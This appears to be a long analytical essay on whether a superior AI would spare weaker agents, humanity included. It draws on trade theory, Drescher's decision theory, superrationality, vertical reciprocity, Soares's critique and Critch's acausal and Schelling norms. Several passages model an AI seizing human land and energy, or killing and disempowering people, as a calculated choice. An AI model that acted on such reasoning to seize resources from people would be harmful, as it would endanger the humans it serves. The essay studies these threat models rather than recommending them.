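C is a thousand times better than A at calculating and a hundred times better at repairs. But C gives up 100 calculations for each repair it makes, while A gives up only 10, so A has what economists call a comparative advantage in repairs. If C gives A 50 calculations per repair, both gain. In an eight-hour day, A makes 8 repairs and receives 400 calculations, five times what it could have produced by calculating. C gives A those 400 calculations instead of losing 800 by making the repairs itself, so it is 400 better off.

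Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein use this idea in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), which concerns future AI systems whose goals conflict with those of humans. They argue that the two sides would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by destroying or permanently disempowering the other. They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They think a right not to suffer needless harm would change little, whereas economic rights would allow many small exchanges, so that each side would lose future gains by attacking.

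In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, an AI system cares only about finding prime numbers and is short of computer chips. It could maintain its own servers better than humans can, but any chip it used for maintenance couldn't be used to search for primes. It might therefore hire humans and pay them with something it can produce easily and they value highly, such as a vaccine. Salib and Goldstein expect mutually beneficial trade to last longer than most people assume, though they accept that it might eventually end.

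This protection is weak because C gains so little from trading with A. C makes 80,000 calculations in a working day, so its gain of 400 is worth only 0.5% of its output, and it would lose little if A went on strike. The gain also exists only while C's time is scarce. If C can copy itself, it can make another worker whenever it needs one, and the scarce resources are then the energy and materials that both A and C use.

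### When resources are worth more than labour

Comparative advantage explains why C would do better to trade with A than to ignore it, but not why C would do better to trade than to take what A has. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this objection in *The Sun Is Big, But Superintelligences Will Not Spare Earth a Little Sunlight* (2024), a reply to people who expect a superintelligent AI to leave the Earth alone because less than a billionth of the Sun's light falls on it. He argues that the very rich do not give away small fractions of their wealth merely because the fractions are small, and that the theory of trade does not guarantee that a party's labour is worth more than the resources that keep it alive. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but that did not save them from slaughter.

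Suppose, in the numerical example, that the land and energy A lives on would let C make 1,000 extra calculations a day. Trading with A brings C only 400 a day, so C would gain 600 more a day by seizing the land and energy. If the seizure uses up 6,000 calculations, C makes up the loss in ten days.

The more C cares about the future, the more reason it now has to seize A's resources, because doing so brings a single loss followed by lasting gains. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, caring about the future favored cooperation, because exploiting A brought a single gain followed by lasting losses. C will seize the resources if 600/(1 − w) is greater than 6,000, which requires w to be above 0.9, and will go on trading if w is lower.

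The strength of the objection depends on which resources are scarce. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that humans could be doomed if AI systems are short of energy and the cheapest way to get more is to cover the Earth with solar panels. If chips are the main constraint, or if energy from space is nearly as cheap, trade could continue for much longer. The objection is strongest in the long run, because an agent that keeps expanding will eventually find a use for whatever the weaker party occupies.

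Peaceful competition could have the same result if A did not own its land and energy, because C would pay up to 1,000 calculations a day for them and A earns only 400. If A did own them, it could sell some to C and live on the proceeds. Secure property is therefore worth more to A than its ability to work, which supports Salib and Goldstein's emphasis on property rights. But a C that can seize the property with little loss to itself has no selfish reason to respect A's ownership, unless it expects stronger agents to treat it as it treats A.

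A could try to deter seizure by making C lose more calculations in the process. If C gives tomorrow 99 per cent of the weight it gives today, it would have to lose at least 60,000 calculations to be deterred. C makes that many in three-quarters of a day, while A would need more than two years.

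## Treating the weak as one hopes the strong will treat oneself

C would have a selfish reason to leave A alone if doing so made a still stronger agent, D, more likely to leave C alone. D has a capacity of 10 million, so C is as far below D as A is below C. If D will treat C as C treats A, C has something to lose by taking A's land.

### An old rule and its missing payoff

In a letter to Lucilius about slaves, the Roman philosopher Seneca similarly advised people to treat their inferiors as they would want a superior to treat them. He imagined a slave owner objecting that he had no master, and answered that the owner was still young and might yet have one.

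Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, attributed a version of the rule to the statistician I. J. Good in a 1993 essay on superhuman intelligence. He called it the "Meta-Golden Rule" and paraphrased it as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge remembered hearing about it in the 1960s but could not find where Good had stated it. He found the idea wonderful and paradoxical, but most of his friends did not believe it because it was hard to say what an agent would gain by following it.

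In ordinary reciprocity, the agent that C helps or harms can later help or harm C. Here A can do nothing for C, and D loses nothing when C mistreats A. C benefits from following the rule only if D's treatment of C is correlated with C's treatment of A. D might find out how C has behaved and respond to it, or D might reason so much like C that they tend to reach the same decision, even without any contact.

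### Acting for the sake of what one cannot cause

The computer scientist Gary Drescher developed the idea of matching decisions in his book *Good and Real* (2006) and used Newcomb's problem to explain the main steps in a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*. In this problem, a benefactor offers someone a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1 million or nothing. The person may take both boxes or only the opaque one. The benefactor has already run a very accurate simulation of the person and put the million in the opaque box only if the simulation took that box alone.

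Whatever the opaque box contains, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more. Yet people who take only the opaque box can expect $1,000,000, versus $1,000 for people who take both. Drescher recommends taking only the opaque box. The million would be there if the person chose that way, and he thinks this is the relation that matters when choosing, even though the choice doesn't cause the money to be there.

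Drescher gives the same advice when both boxes are transparent. In that version, the benefactor simulates what the person would do on seeing the million, and supplies it only if the person would leave the thousand behind. Drescher thinks someone who sees the million should still leave the thousand, because a person disposed to take both would never have seen the million. He admits that this is shockingly counter-intuitive. The case is relevant to C, which might already know that D has spared it and so wonder why it should still spare A.

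In Drescher's version of the prisoner's dilemma, which needs no simulation, two players get $99 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $100 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting therefore brings a dollar more whatever the other player does. But if both are competent and solving the same problem, they should reach the same answer, just as two people who can add will get the same sum. Each can then reason that if it cooperated, the other would too, and $99 is better than $1. Douglas Hofstadter named this reasoning superrationality.

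Drescher then drops the assumption that the two players help each other. My decision whether to help one person may match a different person's decision whether to help me. The person who helps me may never learn what I did, and may even have helped me before I chose. This provides the link that Good's rule lacked, since C can spare A on the grounds that D's decision about C may match C's own.

In a 2006 review of Drescher's *Good and Real*, Clark thought that Drescher might have grounded the golden rule in enlightened self-interest without relying on anything beyond the physical world. Clark did not find the reasoning intuitive on a first reading, however. A 2009 review on the blog Bayesian Investor accepts Drescher's conclusions but rejects his argument for them. Drescher places his "subjunctive relation" between causation and correlation, and the reviewer cannot see why it should count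 for more than a correlation unless it is really a form of causation.

The objection matters because some correlations give an agent no reason to act. Suppose that agents from peaceful parts of the universe tend to spare the weak and also tend to have kind neighbours. If C spares A, that is evidence that C's neighbours are kind, but it does not make them kind. For Drescher's argument to work, C and D must reach matching decisions by working through the same reasons. He conceded in the talk that he had no formal theory of this relation, only test cases that such a theory should get right.

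### Drescher's argument about weaker agents

Applied to agents of unequal strength, the argument runs as follows:

1. I am considering harming a weaker agent because I would gain by it and the agent could not stop me.
2. A stronger agent may be considering harming me for the same reason.
3. If we reason alike and my reasons are good enough for me, the stronger agent will find the same reasons good enough, so far as its relation to me matches my relation to the weaker agent.
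4. I would lose more if the stronger agent harmed me than I would gain by harming the weaker one.
5. So I should not harm the weaker agent.

Step 3 is the most demanding, because two relations can match in some ways and not in others. C and D may both want more land, but C might need A's land to survive while D only wants C's for amusement. C could then take A's land without implying that D should take C's. The argument also gives both C and D a motive to look for differences that excuse their own conduct.

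Drescher himself holds that many beings have moral status, but he excludes those that do not make choices, where making a choice means weighing alternatives and selecting one for the sake of a goal. If C breaks up a rock for ore, C has no reason to fear that D will break up C on the same grounds, because C makes choices and the rock does not. The capacity to make choices therefore works as a threshold for moral status, but the threshold is based on what C wants from D, not on anything C owes to A.

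A's ability to choose has a smaller role in the argument than this suggests. C's and D's decisions must match, and A only receives the result. A's ability to choose matters because it makes A's position resemble C's. An agent that could feel pain but not choose would resemble C in a different respect, and Drescher would need to explain why that resemblance matters less.

A reader discussing the book on the forum LessWrong argued that if fish have no moral status because they do not make choices in Drescher's sense, it would seem permissible to torture them by stimulating the pain centres in their brains for some small useful end. The reader thought this was plainly wrong, and concluded that suffering matters in itself while symmetries between agents have no obvious moral weight.

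A defender of Drescher answered that denying fish moral status means only that an agent need not count their pain against an action. The agent would still have to ask what its reasons for hurting fish would imply in other situations. This clarifies the view but concedes the point in dispute, because the reader thinks the agent should count the fish's pain. Drescher's supporters could reply that fish do choose, for instance between food and safety. That reply would protect fish, but not a newborn who can suffer but cannot yet weigh alternatives.

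C might also adopt a wider rule and spare everything that suffers, hoping that D would do the same. But if C both suffers and makes choices, the narrower rule already covers it. C would have no selfish reason to accept the extra restrictions of the wider rule unless it expected D to doubt whether C really makes choices.

### How alike the agents must be

The case for correlated decisions is strongest in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes this situation for a language model whose opponent has the same weights (the numbers that determine how a model responds). A copy that decides to cooperate has strong evidence that its twin will too.

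Yet, as the paper's title states, reinforcement learning in such games made the model Kimi more favourable to causal decision theory, which tells an agent to consider only what its action causes. A plausible explanation is that the copies' outputs are partly random, so they sometimes choose differently, and the copy that defects then scores higher. Training that rewards each copy for its own score can therefore make copies more likely to defect, even against each other.

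The agents do not have to be copies for the argument to work. In Drescher's game, let q₁ be the chance that the other player cooperates if I cooperate, and q₀ the chance that it cooperates if I defect. My expected winnings are:

Cooperate: 99q₁

Defect: 100q₀ + (1 − q₀) = 99q₀ + 1

Cooperating is better when q₁ − q₀ is greater than 1/99, or about one percentage point. This threshold is low because cooperating costs me only $1, while the other player's cooperation is worth $99 to me. If cooperating cost more, our decisions would have to match more closely.

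Hofstadter tested whether intelligent people would reach the same answer. In 1983 he invited 20 people to play a single-round prisoner's dilemma, in which each person made one choice that applied against all 19 others. Two cooperators earned $3 each and two defectors $1 each, while a lone defector earned $5 and a lone cooperator nothing. Fourteen people defected and six cooperated. Each defector earned $43 and each cooperator $15, though everyone would have earned $57 if all had cooperated. The split shows that clever people with the same information can reason their way to opposite answers, but it doesn't show how far any one person's choice was evidence about the others'.

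Drescher recognised this weakness. His argument assumes that every participant is perfectly rational and knows that the others are. He hoped that a weaker link would remain among people of limited rationality, but said he knew of no satisfactory treatment of the question.

In 2017 Caspar Oesterheld extended superrationality to agents who can never meet. If the universe is very large, it probably contains many agents that reason about cooperation in similar ways. My choice may be only slight evidence of what each of them will choose, but there are so many that the expected benefit of cooperating could still be large. Oesterheld argued that these agents would gain the most if they all promoted the same weighted sum of everyone's values. Once I know exactly what the others have decided, my choice gives me no further evidence about them, so the argument no longer applies.

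Oesterheld also argued that helping an agent brings no return of this kind unless that agent cooperates for superrational reasons too. D might spare C because C is a fellow cooperator, but C could follow the same policy and still take everything from A if A had never considered this reasoning. To count on C's protection, A would have to understand the reasoning and act on it when dealing with agents weaker than itself.

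Oesterheld and several colleagues later showed how agents could cooperate when all they can observe is a single number measuring how different their policies are. Suppose each agent cooperates only if this number is below a threshold it has set. An agent that lowers its threshold will defect more often, but its policy also becomes more different from its partner's, so the partner defects more often too. In their example, the agent loses more from its partner's extra defection than it gains from its own. They proved that observing this number is enough to sustain every cooperative outcome that full knowledge of each other's policies would allow.

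This makes cooperation between imperfectly similar agents more plausible, but it requires each to lose something when the other defects. If D loses nothing when C defects, D has no reason to care how similar C is. C also cannot measure its similarity to a D it has never encountered.

### Acting as if chance assigned the roles

The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull offer another reason why a strong agent might consider the weaker party's position. They modelled an agent they call *Homo moralis*, which cares partly about its own payoff and partly about what its payoff would be if everyone acted as it does:

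u(x, y) = (1 − κ)·π(x, y) + κ·π(x, x)

Here π is the agent's material payoff, x its own strategy and y the other agent's. The number κ runs from 0, for a purely selfish agent, to 1, for one that considers only what would happen if the other agent used the same strategy. When the roles in an interaction differ, the model assigns them by chance, so a strategy has to specify what the agent would do in each.

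Suppose an agent has an equal chance of being the stronger or the weaker party. Sparing the weak costs the stronger party c, and the weaker party loses b if the stronger does not spare it. An agent that adopts the strategy of sparing gives up c half the time. The part of its motivation that imagines everyone acting alike also credits it with avoiding the loss of b half the time. It therefore spares the weak when:

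½κb > ½c, or κb > c

If b is 1,000 and c is 1, any κ above 0.001 is enough. An agent could therefore be almost entirely selfish and still spare the weak when it gives up little by doing so.

Alger and Weibull also asked which agents natural selection would favour. If agents can't observe each other's motives, the stable value of κ equals the degree to which agents meet their own type more often than chance would produce. If agents meet at random, this value is zero, and selfish agents do best. This result is much more limited than the claim, sometimes made, that this kind of morality beats every other strategy in the long run.

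The model also assumes that agents with a given disposition are weak as often as they are strong, so a disposition to spare the weak protects others who share it. But C is always the stronger party in its dealings with A. If agents like C are never the weaker party in any dealings, selection does not favor the disposition among them, although a C that already had it would still act on it.

### A condition for sparing the weak

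C's choice depends on four quantities. Let p be the chance that C will meet a stronger agent and r the rise in the chance that this agent will spare C if C spares others. Let b be C's loss if the stronger agent does not spare it, and c the cost to C of sparing the weak. Sparing the weak is then in C's interest when:

p × r × b > c

| p | r | b | c | p × r × b | Better for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
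| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 1 | 5 | Sparing the weak |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1 | Not sparing them |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.05 | Not sparing them |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 100 | 1 | 0.5 | Not sparing them |

The top two rows differ only in r, and that difference reverses the verdict. With the other values in those rows held fixed, the verdict changes at r = 0.01. Agents know less about r than about any of the other values. Nobody has measured how strongly the decisions of unequal agents match, and there may be no way to measure it before they meet.

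The value of r also depends on C's theory of choice. A causal decision theorist would count only the chance that D learns how C treated A and responds to it. Drescher would add the chance that D reaches the same decision by the same reasoning. So two agents could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether to spare A.

The value of r could also be negative. A stronger agent might prefer to ally with agents that have grown as fast as possible, or might find C easier to defeat because C left resources to A. This is a reason for caution when b is enormous. An agent that expects to live for billions of years might conclude that even a tiny chance of earning D's mercy justifies almost any sacrifice, but a tiny chance that showing mercy counts against it would support the opposite conclusion.

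The condition becomes harder to meet when A holds valuable resources. In the earlier trade example, C could gain 600 more calculations a day by seizing A's land and energy than by trading. If D would end C's whole output of about 80,000 calculations a day, p × r must exceed 600/80,000, or 0.0075. With p at 0.1, r would have to be more than 0.075, so an r of 0.05 would no longer be enough to save A.

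Delay also matters, because C gives something up now to spare A but may not meet D for a very long time. If C gives each year 99 per cent of the weight of the year before, a loss of 1,000 units a century from now counts as about 366, which still favours sparing A when p is 0.1, r is 0.05 and c is 1. The same loss a thousand years from now counts as only 0.04. Patience made C more likely to seize A's resources in the trade example, but here it makes C more likely to spare A, because only a patient C will care about meeting D in the distant future.

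C can also spare A while giving up less. In the second row of the table, C would not give up 1 unit to spare the weak, but it would give up 0.05 to keep a few of them alive on a small reserve, if that had the same effect on D. However, a D that reasoned the same way might offer C only a small reserve too. C would then lose nearly everything, and the benefit of its restraint would be much smaller than b.

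### Vertical reciprocity and its critics

A LessWrong post develops these ideas into a proposal for an alliance of agents at every level of power. Its central rule, vertical reciprocity, is that each agent treats weaker agents well as part of a pattern in which stronger agents treat it well. An agent can join without meeting any other member, by working out the rule and obeying it. If it later meets a stronger member, that member will recognise that it has kept the rule and help it. According to the post, the alliance should attract more members than any other, because it excludes nobody who keeps the rule, and should therefore become stronger than any single agent.

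The proposal combines matching reasoning with the use of an agent's record. Using the record avoids much of the dispute about Drescher's subjunctive relation, because C's conduct could then cause D to treat C better. But this requires D to be able to find out what C did and to prefer rewarding C to taking C's resources. A defender on another forum observed that treating the weak badly and treating them well can both be stable patterns, and that the kinder one is stable because agents penalise anyone who departs from it. The defender expected agents to move to the kinder pattern because everyone does better under it. However, this benefit extends only to agents that expect to be weak at some point. An agent that will always be the strongest does better under the harsh pattern and has little reason to help change it.

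Critics of the post doubted that the strongest agent would believe in anything stronger. One imagined a lion deciding whether to spare the gazelles. The post had warned of dragons that can kill lions, but this lion sees only a big empty universe, so it kills the gazelles whether or not the dragons exist.

The author replied that a newly powerful AI could not be confident of its position. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, so older and stronger civilisations may have had time to develop, even if nobody has detected them. The AI would have to bet that it was the first powerful agent within reach and would grow faster than any later one. But the author also granted that intelligent life might be very rare and that the expansion of the universe limits how far anyone can travel, either of which could make p tiny.

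A further problem arises if every agent knows its rank in strength. The strongest has nothing to gain by sparing anyone. The next strongest knows this, so it cannot secure the strongest agent's mercy by sparing those below it, and the same reasoning applies to each weaker agent down to A. Cooperation unravels similarly in a repeated game with a known end. Uncertainty about rank can prevent this, because an agent that might have a superior still has a reason to spare those below it.

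Drescher's reasoning about the transparent boxes may also give the strongest agent a reason to spare the weak, if it was once weak itself and survived because stronger agents spared it. It already has what it wanted from them, just as the person in front of the boxes already sees the million. If Drescher is right, it should still spare the weak, to the extent that its decision matches the one those stronger agents made. Few agents in that position would find the argument compelling, since they could stop sparing the weak without losing anything they now have.

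Members of the alliance would have to spend resources on communicating, investigating one another's conduct and guarding against agents that pretend to be weaker or kinder than they are. One critic argued that including humanity might take more from some members than humanity could ever return. The author answered that protecting the weak should take few resources because they need so little. This is a good answer about food and space, but not about surveillance, because D may need a great deal of resources to establish that C really spared A and did not fabricate the evidence.

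An agent that spares nobody may also outgrow the alliance. One commenter imagined two civilisations that start from the same point, where one spends resources accommodating weaker allies and the other seizes whatever it can, and could not tell which would win when they met. The author proposed that the alliance keep its weak members in small protected "islands" and concentrate at first on growth and defence.

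The size of the handicap depends on how the alliance provides for the weak. Suppose an agent with no commitment to the weak grows by 10 per cent per period, while a continuing commitment slows the alliance's growth to 9.9 per cent. If both start at the same size, the uncommitted agent is about 10 per cent larger after 100 periods and about two and a half times as large after 1,000. If the alliance instead sets aside 1 per cent of its resources once, it stays 1 per cent behind permanently. The alliance could therefore set aside islands for the weak without falling further behind, but their inhabitants would have no share in the growth.

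*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that a decision theory can maximise an agent's expected utility without helping its followers gain more resources than others. The agents C eventually meets will be those that survived and spread, and they may include few superrational cooperators. The paper also distinguishes strategies that turn out best from those that were best given what an agent knew at the time. War leaves both sides worse off than an agreement they could have made, but each may still have had good reason to risk it. Even very intelligent agents may therefore fail to form an alliance that would have suited them all.

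C could accept vertical reciprocity but also try to restrict it to agents above some higher level of power. This leaves open what threshold unequal agents would agree on.

### Whether such reasoning makes agents kind

Nate Soares's *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022) is the best-known attack on hopes of this sort. It concerns logical decision theories, which, like Drescher's, let an agent consider what depends on its decision even without a causal link. Soares was answering people who thought an AI devoted to making paperclips might leave humanity a few stars or galaxies for game-theoretic reasons.

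Soares changes Newcomb's problem to show the mistake. An entity called Omicron puts $1 million in one box and $1,000 in the other, regardless of what the agent will choose. An agent that follows logical decision theory then takes both boxes. It would have taken one box in the original problem only because the million depended on that choice. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser cooperates with another such agent only because it gets more paperclips that way.

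This is a convincing reply to anyone who thinks that superrational agents are friendly by nature. It doesn't refute vertical reciprocity, in which C spares A because it wants D's restraint, but defenders of that idea must show that D's decision depends on C's. If D would make the same choice whether or not C spared A, then C is in the position of someone facing Omicron and should take everything. Soares also denied that humans could claim credit for such a bargain. If an AI destroyed nearly everything humans valued and other beings then saved what remained, humans would be "banking on the competence and compassion of aliens", not trading with the AI.

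One commenter on the forum suggested that a fully developed theory might require an agent to choose as it would have before it knew which agent it was. C would then give weight to the possibility of being A, much as the parties do in Rawls's original position. The commenter offered this only as the most plausible way for decision theory to help humans, and acknowledged that it could be crazy.

Another participant questioned why an agent that already knows its own values and strength would adopt such a policy. It might do so because other agents' decisions to adopt it would match its own, but agents whose decisions are correlated in this way could already cooperate without pretending not to know who they were. A third commenter thought that competition could favour compassionate agents only by favouring whole groups of them, and that a single dominant agent would face no such competition.

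Other critics think Soares and Yudkowsky are too quick to dismiss the possibility that an AI would spend a tiny fraction of its resources on humans. One of them nevertheless warned that such an AI might kill hundreds of millions of people in a conflict, or while racing against rival AIs, and then give most of the survivors a choice between being frozen and being killed. C could treat A the same way and still claim to have spared some of the weak, but if D's decisions matched C's, C could expect no better from D.

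## Which line unequal agents could agree on

C and its equals could practise vertical reciprocity among themselves and protect only agents at or above their own level, which would leave A out. Supporters of the wider practice reply that D and its equals could then do the same and draw the line above C. D can use any reason C gives for drawing the line at one's own level.

If every agent draws the line at its own level, the result is the relative-intelligence rule with the ratio R set barely above 1. If each draws it at a tenth of its own level, R is barely above 10. Each agent could claim to follow a threshold principle, since it protects everyone above a certain line, but the line depends on which agent draws it. To share a threshold principle, A, C and D must settle on one line, and each would gain most from a different one.

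### Four agents and four lines

Suppose four agents have capacities of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and each deals with the other three. If the agreed line leaves the weaker agent in a pair unprotected, that agent loses 10. If the line protects it, the stronger agent loses 1. These numbers are illustrative. The table adds up what each agent loses in its three dealings.

| Line | Agent at 1 | Agent at 10 | Agent at 100 | Agent at 1,000 | Average |
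|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 30 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 8.25 |
| 100 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 1 | 12.75 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 15 |

Each agent loses nothing when the line is at its own level, because all stronger agents must spare it and it owes nothing to weaker ones. If an agent does not know its rank and thinks all four equally likely, its expected loss is the average of the four agents' losses. It therefore prefers the line at 1, because raising the line saves the stronger agent in each affected pair 1 but makes the weaker agent lose 10. With other numbers, the lowest line would still be best for such an agent, as long as weaker agents lose more without protection than stronger agents lose by sparing them.

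An agent that knows it is the strongest loses 3, 2, 1 and then 0 as the line rises, so it prefers the highest line. If it is unsure of its rank and considers the three lower ranks equally likely, the highest line is its best choice only when it is more than 86 per cent sure of being the strongest.

Even agents that know their ranks might stop short of the highest line. Suppose the line starts at 1, and the agents it currently protects vote on whether to raise it to the next agent's level. Short-sighted voters would raise it to 10 by three votes to one, then to 100 by two votes to one. The strongest agent, now able to raise the line by force, would move it to 1,000 and exclude everyone else.

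If voters instead look ahead, the agent at 100 sees that a line at 100 would soon move to 1,000 and that the agent itself would then lose 10, so it sides with the agent at 10 to keep the line at 10. But since the line will stop there, the three stronger agents can safely exclude the agent at 1, and each gains by doing so. The warning that stronger agents could do the same to them therefore deters agents from excluding others only if the exclusion would start a chain that reaches them.

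### Which beings belong in the lottery

The average in the table includes the possibility that the chooser turns out to be the agent at 1. If that agent is a cow, the chooser can rule this out, because cows do not compare thresholds. The expected losses for the four lines, averaged over the other three ranks, are then 2, 1, 7 and 10. The line at 10 now has the lowest expected loss, and it excludes the cow.

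An agent choosing without knowing its rank will generally put the line at the level of the weakest being it might turn out to be. This reasoning cannot be used to determine which beings deserve protection, because someone must first decide which beings the agent might turn out to be.

Tom Regan argued against Rawls that if the parties in the original position can be ignorant of their talents and social position, they should also be ignorant of their species, and would then protect the members of every species equally. *Contractualism and Animals*, a chapter of a 1992 book by the philosopher Peter Carruthers, rejects this proposal. On Carruthers's view, rational agents construct morality so that they can live together, which explains where moral rules come from and why anyone cares about them. He argues that including animals would give up that explanation. He also considers letting some of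 the parties represent animals, and asks why others should not then speak for plants, mountains or ancient buildings.

The comparison with buildings is weak because a cow, unlike a building, has a point of view from which things can go well or badly for it. Carruthers's appeal to the source of morality is more serious, but C could try to make the same appeal by saying that agents at its level constructed their rules so that they could live with one another, and that A had no part in this.

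In *The Animals Issue*, a later essay that modifies the book's position, Carruthers gives an answer to C. The essay sets a demanding standard for rational agents: they can govern their behaviour by universal rules and consider the costs and benefits of everyone's adopting them. All such agents, including any rational Martians, have the same standing whatever group they belong to. In the version of contractualism that Carruthers takes from Scanlon, each could veto a rule that left it out, so C cannot exclude A if A is a rational agent in this sense. But the veto exists only in an imagined agreement among parties who all want terms that nobody could reasonably reject, so it has no force against an actual C that does not share this aim.

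The stronger agents might still put the weakest position back in the lottery out of self-interest, if they could end up there. Suppose each of the three has a chance s of being reduced to a capacity of 1. Each agent's expected loss is 2(1 − s) with the line at 1, and (1 − s) + 30s with the line at 10. The lower line is better for them when s is above 1/31, or about 3 per cent.

Carruthers considers a similar argument for protecting people with severe dementia and raises two objections. Some people say they would rather be killed quickly than live in that condition. It is also doubtful whether someone who has lost all their memories, beliefs and desires is still the person who wanted the protection. If stronger rivals overtook an agent such as C, it would keep its capacity and so would not fall below a fixed line. C therefore needs this insurance only if it might lose capacity or if others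 might raise the line.

### Norms reached without contact

Agents that never meet cannot bargain over a line, but they might still work out the same one. *Acausal normalcy* (2023), an essay by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, concerns civilisations that influence one another's choices only by reasoning about one another. Writers on this subject often imagine two civilisations that simulate each other and agree to each produce something the other values. Critch argues that proving things about each other would take much less computation than simulating each other. He also thinks a civilisation would do better to ask what a whole society of distant civilisations would accept than to look for a single trading partner. He thinks moral philosophers have long been doing something roughly like this.

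Such reasoning seems to go round in a circle, since each agent will keep a norm only if the others will, and they are waiting for the same assurance. Critch's answer relies on Payor's lemma, a result in the logic of provability. Let x be the statement that all the agents keep the norm, and write □x for "x is provable". Suppose the agents will keep the norm if they can prove that a proof of x would be enough to make x true. Then x follows in six lines:

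1. x → (□x → x), because a true statement follows from anything.
2. □x → □(□x → x), because if x is provable, so is whatever line 1 derives from it.
3. □(□x → x) → x, which is the assumption about the agents.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), because line 4 now has a proof.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

The agents can therefore trust one another to keep the norm without reasoning endlessly about each other's thoughts. But the lemma applies to any norm that satisfies line 3. A group of strong agents could use it to coordinate on sparing only one another, so it gives no reason to prefer a low threshold to a high one.

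Critch bases the norms on respect for boundaries, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence, a computer firewall or a national border. Respecting a boundary means seeking the consent of whoever is on the other side before crossing it. He suggests that distant civilisations would widely accept such norms because living things and societies need boundaries to exist and function. Under such a norm, aliens should obtain humanity's consent in some form before visiting Earth. He leaves the full argument for another occasion.

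Critch acknowledges that people already break these norms, and he strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey them. He hopes only that thinking about the norms might make people somewhat kinder, and does not offer them as a solution to AI safety.

In a comment on the essay, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked why anyone should expect a set of norms to emerge, when each civilisation might instead work out its ultimate values and merge them with everyone else's into a single goal. Critch replied that merging values also raises questions about boundaries, because a civilisation has to decide whether to merge and on what terms, and must guard against partners that exaggerate their preferences to gain a larger share. This is a good reply, but a merger would be risky for A even if everyone were honest, because stronger parties could insist on giving A's values very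 little weight.

### Schelling goodness

*Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (Critch, 2026) explains in more detail how unlike agents might arrive at the same norm. The title refers to Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate without communicating. They often succeed by choosing a focal point, an option that each expects the others to choose. For example, two people who have to meet in Paris but haven't arranged a time or place will probably try the Eiffel Tower at noon.

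Critch applies this idea to moral questions. Imagine asking members of a very broad population of civilisations, separately, whether stealing is good or bad. Each is trying to give the most common answer and knows that the others are too. The answer most would give is the Schelling answer for that population.

Critch argues that stealing is bad because any group with plans and resources needs fairly stable expectations about who controls what, and stealing upsets them. In a civilisation that endorsed stealing, every part would have to devote a lot of its resources to guarding itself against the others. This argument is short and general, so very different minds could find it, and each could expect the others to find it too. It also applies between groups, and between groups of groups, a property Critch calls scale invariance. If theft damages a society of individuals, it should also damage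 a society of civilisations.

Drawing the line at each agent's own level does badly by this standard. If A, C and D each do this, they draw three different lines, and none of those lines is focal. For a line to be shared, agents at every level would have to put it in the same place.

However, scale differs from capacity. A civilisation is large because it has many members, and it can respect their boundaries because it depends on them. C might be a single agent that depends on nobody. Even a whole that depends on its parts may not spare each of them. A human body cannot live without cells, but it routinely destroys those it no longer needs.

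The norms in the 2026 essay are considerations for or against an action, and other considerations can outweigh them. An agent can also recognise the Schelling answer without following it. Critch recalls communities where everyone would clearly have expected everyone else to answer that "premarital sex is bad", although most people there were having premarital sex. C might likewise know which line is the Schelling answer and ignore it.

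An agent that understands less than the others may also misjudge which line they would agree on. In one of Critch's examples, 10 per cent of a population consider something good for a simple reason, 20 per cent consider it bad for a simple reason, and the other 70 per cent consider it good for a reason that is hard to follow. An agent that cannot follow the hard reason might guess that the focal answer is "bad". Similarly, if the line that C and D find obvious depends on ideas A cannot understand, A could obey the wrong line in good faith.

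Focal points also depend on who takes part. One reader of the essay, who had lived in Paris for most of their life, thought first of the square in front of Notre-Dame, not the Eiffel Tower. Critch expects large civilisations to disproportionately influence the Schelling answer, because they contain more of the population. If most of those answering resemble C and D, the line that seems obvious to them may be well above A. Deciding who belongs in the population therefore raises the same problem as deciding who belongs in the lottery.

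### How far down such norms would reach

The wording of the question also matters. Another reader suggested that some civilisations would split Critch's question about stealing in two, and agree that stealing from one's own group is bad and stealing from outsiders is good. Critch replied that groups belong to a larger system, which theft between them would damage. This is convincing when the groups are similar in strength, because each can disrupt the other's plans, but less so when one group can take what it likes from the other without disruption to itself.

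Critch's definition of stealing contains a threshold. The victim must be "capable of mutual coordination", and the taking must upset expectations about who controls what. The definition deliberately leaves out stable, expected predation and parasitism. If C has always taken whatever it wanted from A, and A has come to expect it, C's taking may not count as stealing. The weak creatures in Hume's example would be in the same position as A.

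Some of Critch's other proposed answers would help A more. He thinks it is Schelling-bad to permanently rule out a class of intelligent systems as coordination partners, and Schelling-bad for one civilisation to destroy another. But he omits his detailed arguments for these answers so that readers can test whether they reach them independently.

The more powerful an agent is, the less it may gain by joining an agreement. A reader of *Acausal normalcy* expected that aliens would feel free to visit Earth without asking, since humans have so little to contribute. *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas* (Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues, 2025) reaches the conclusion in its title using evolutionary game theory. It models agents that interact directly, so the result does not refute the idea that agents could reach norms by reasoning alone. But it weakens the hope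 that civilisations would develop such norms by dealing with weaker neighbours and then extend them to strangers.

Another reader proposed to Critch that "good" was the Schelling answer to whether it is good or bad to exploit sentient beings that have no effective power. Critch speculated that it was not, because sentient beings would generally like "some kind of cosmic insurance contract" in case they became powerless themselves. He was less confident of this than of the norm against stealing, and not at all confident about how widely agents would follow it. The reader pointed out that no powerful being had come to stop people on Earth from mistreating others.

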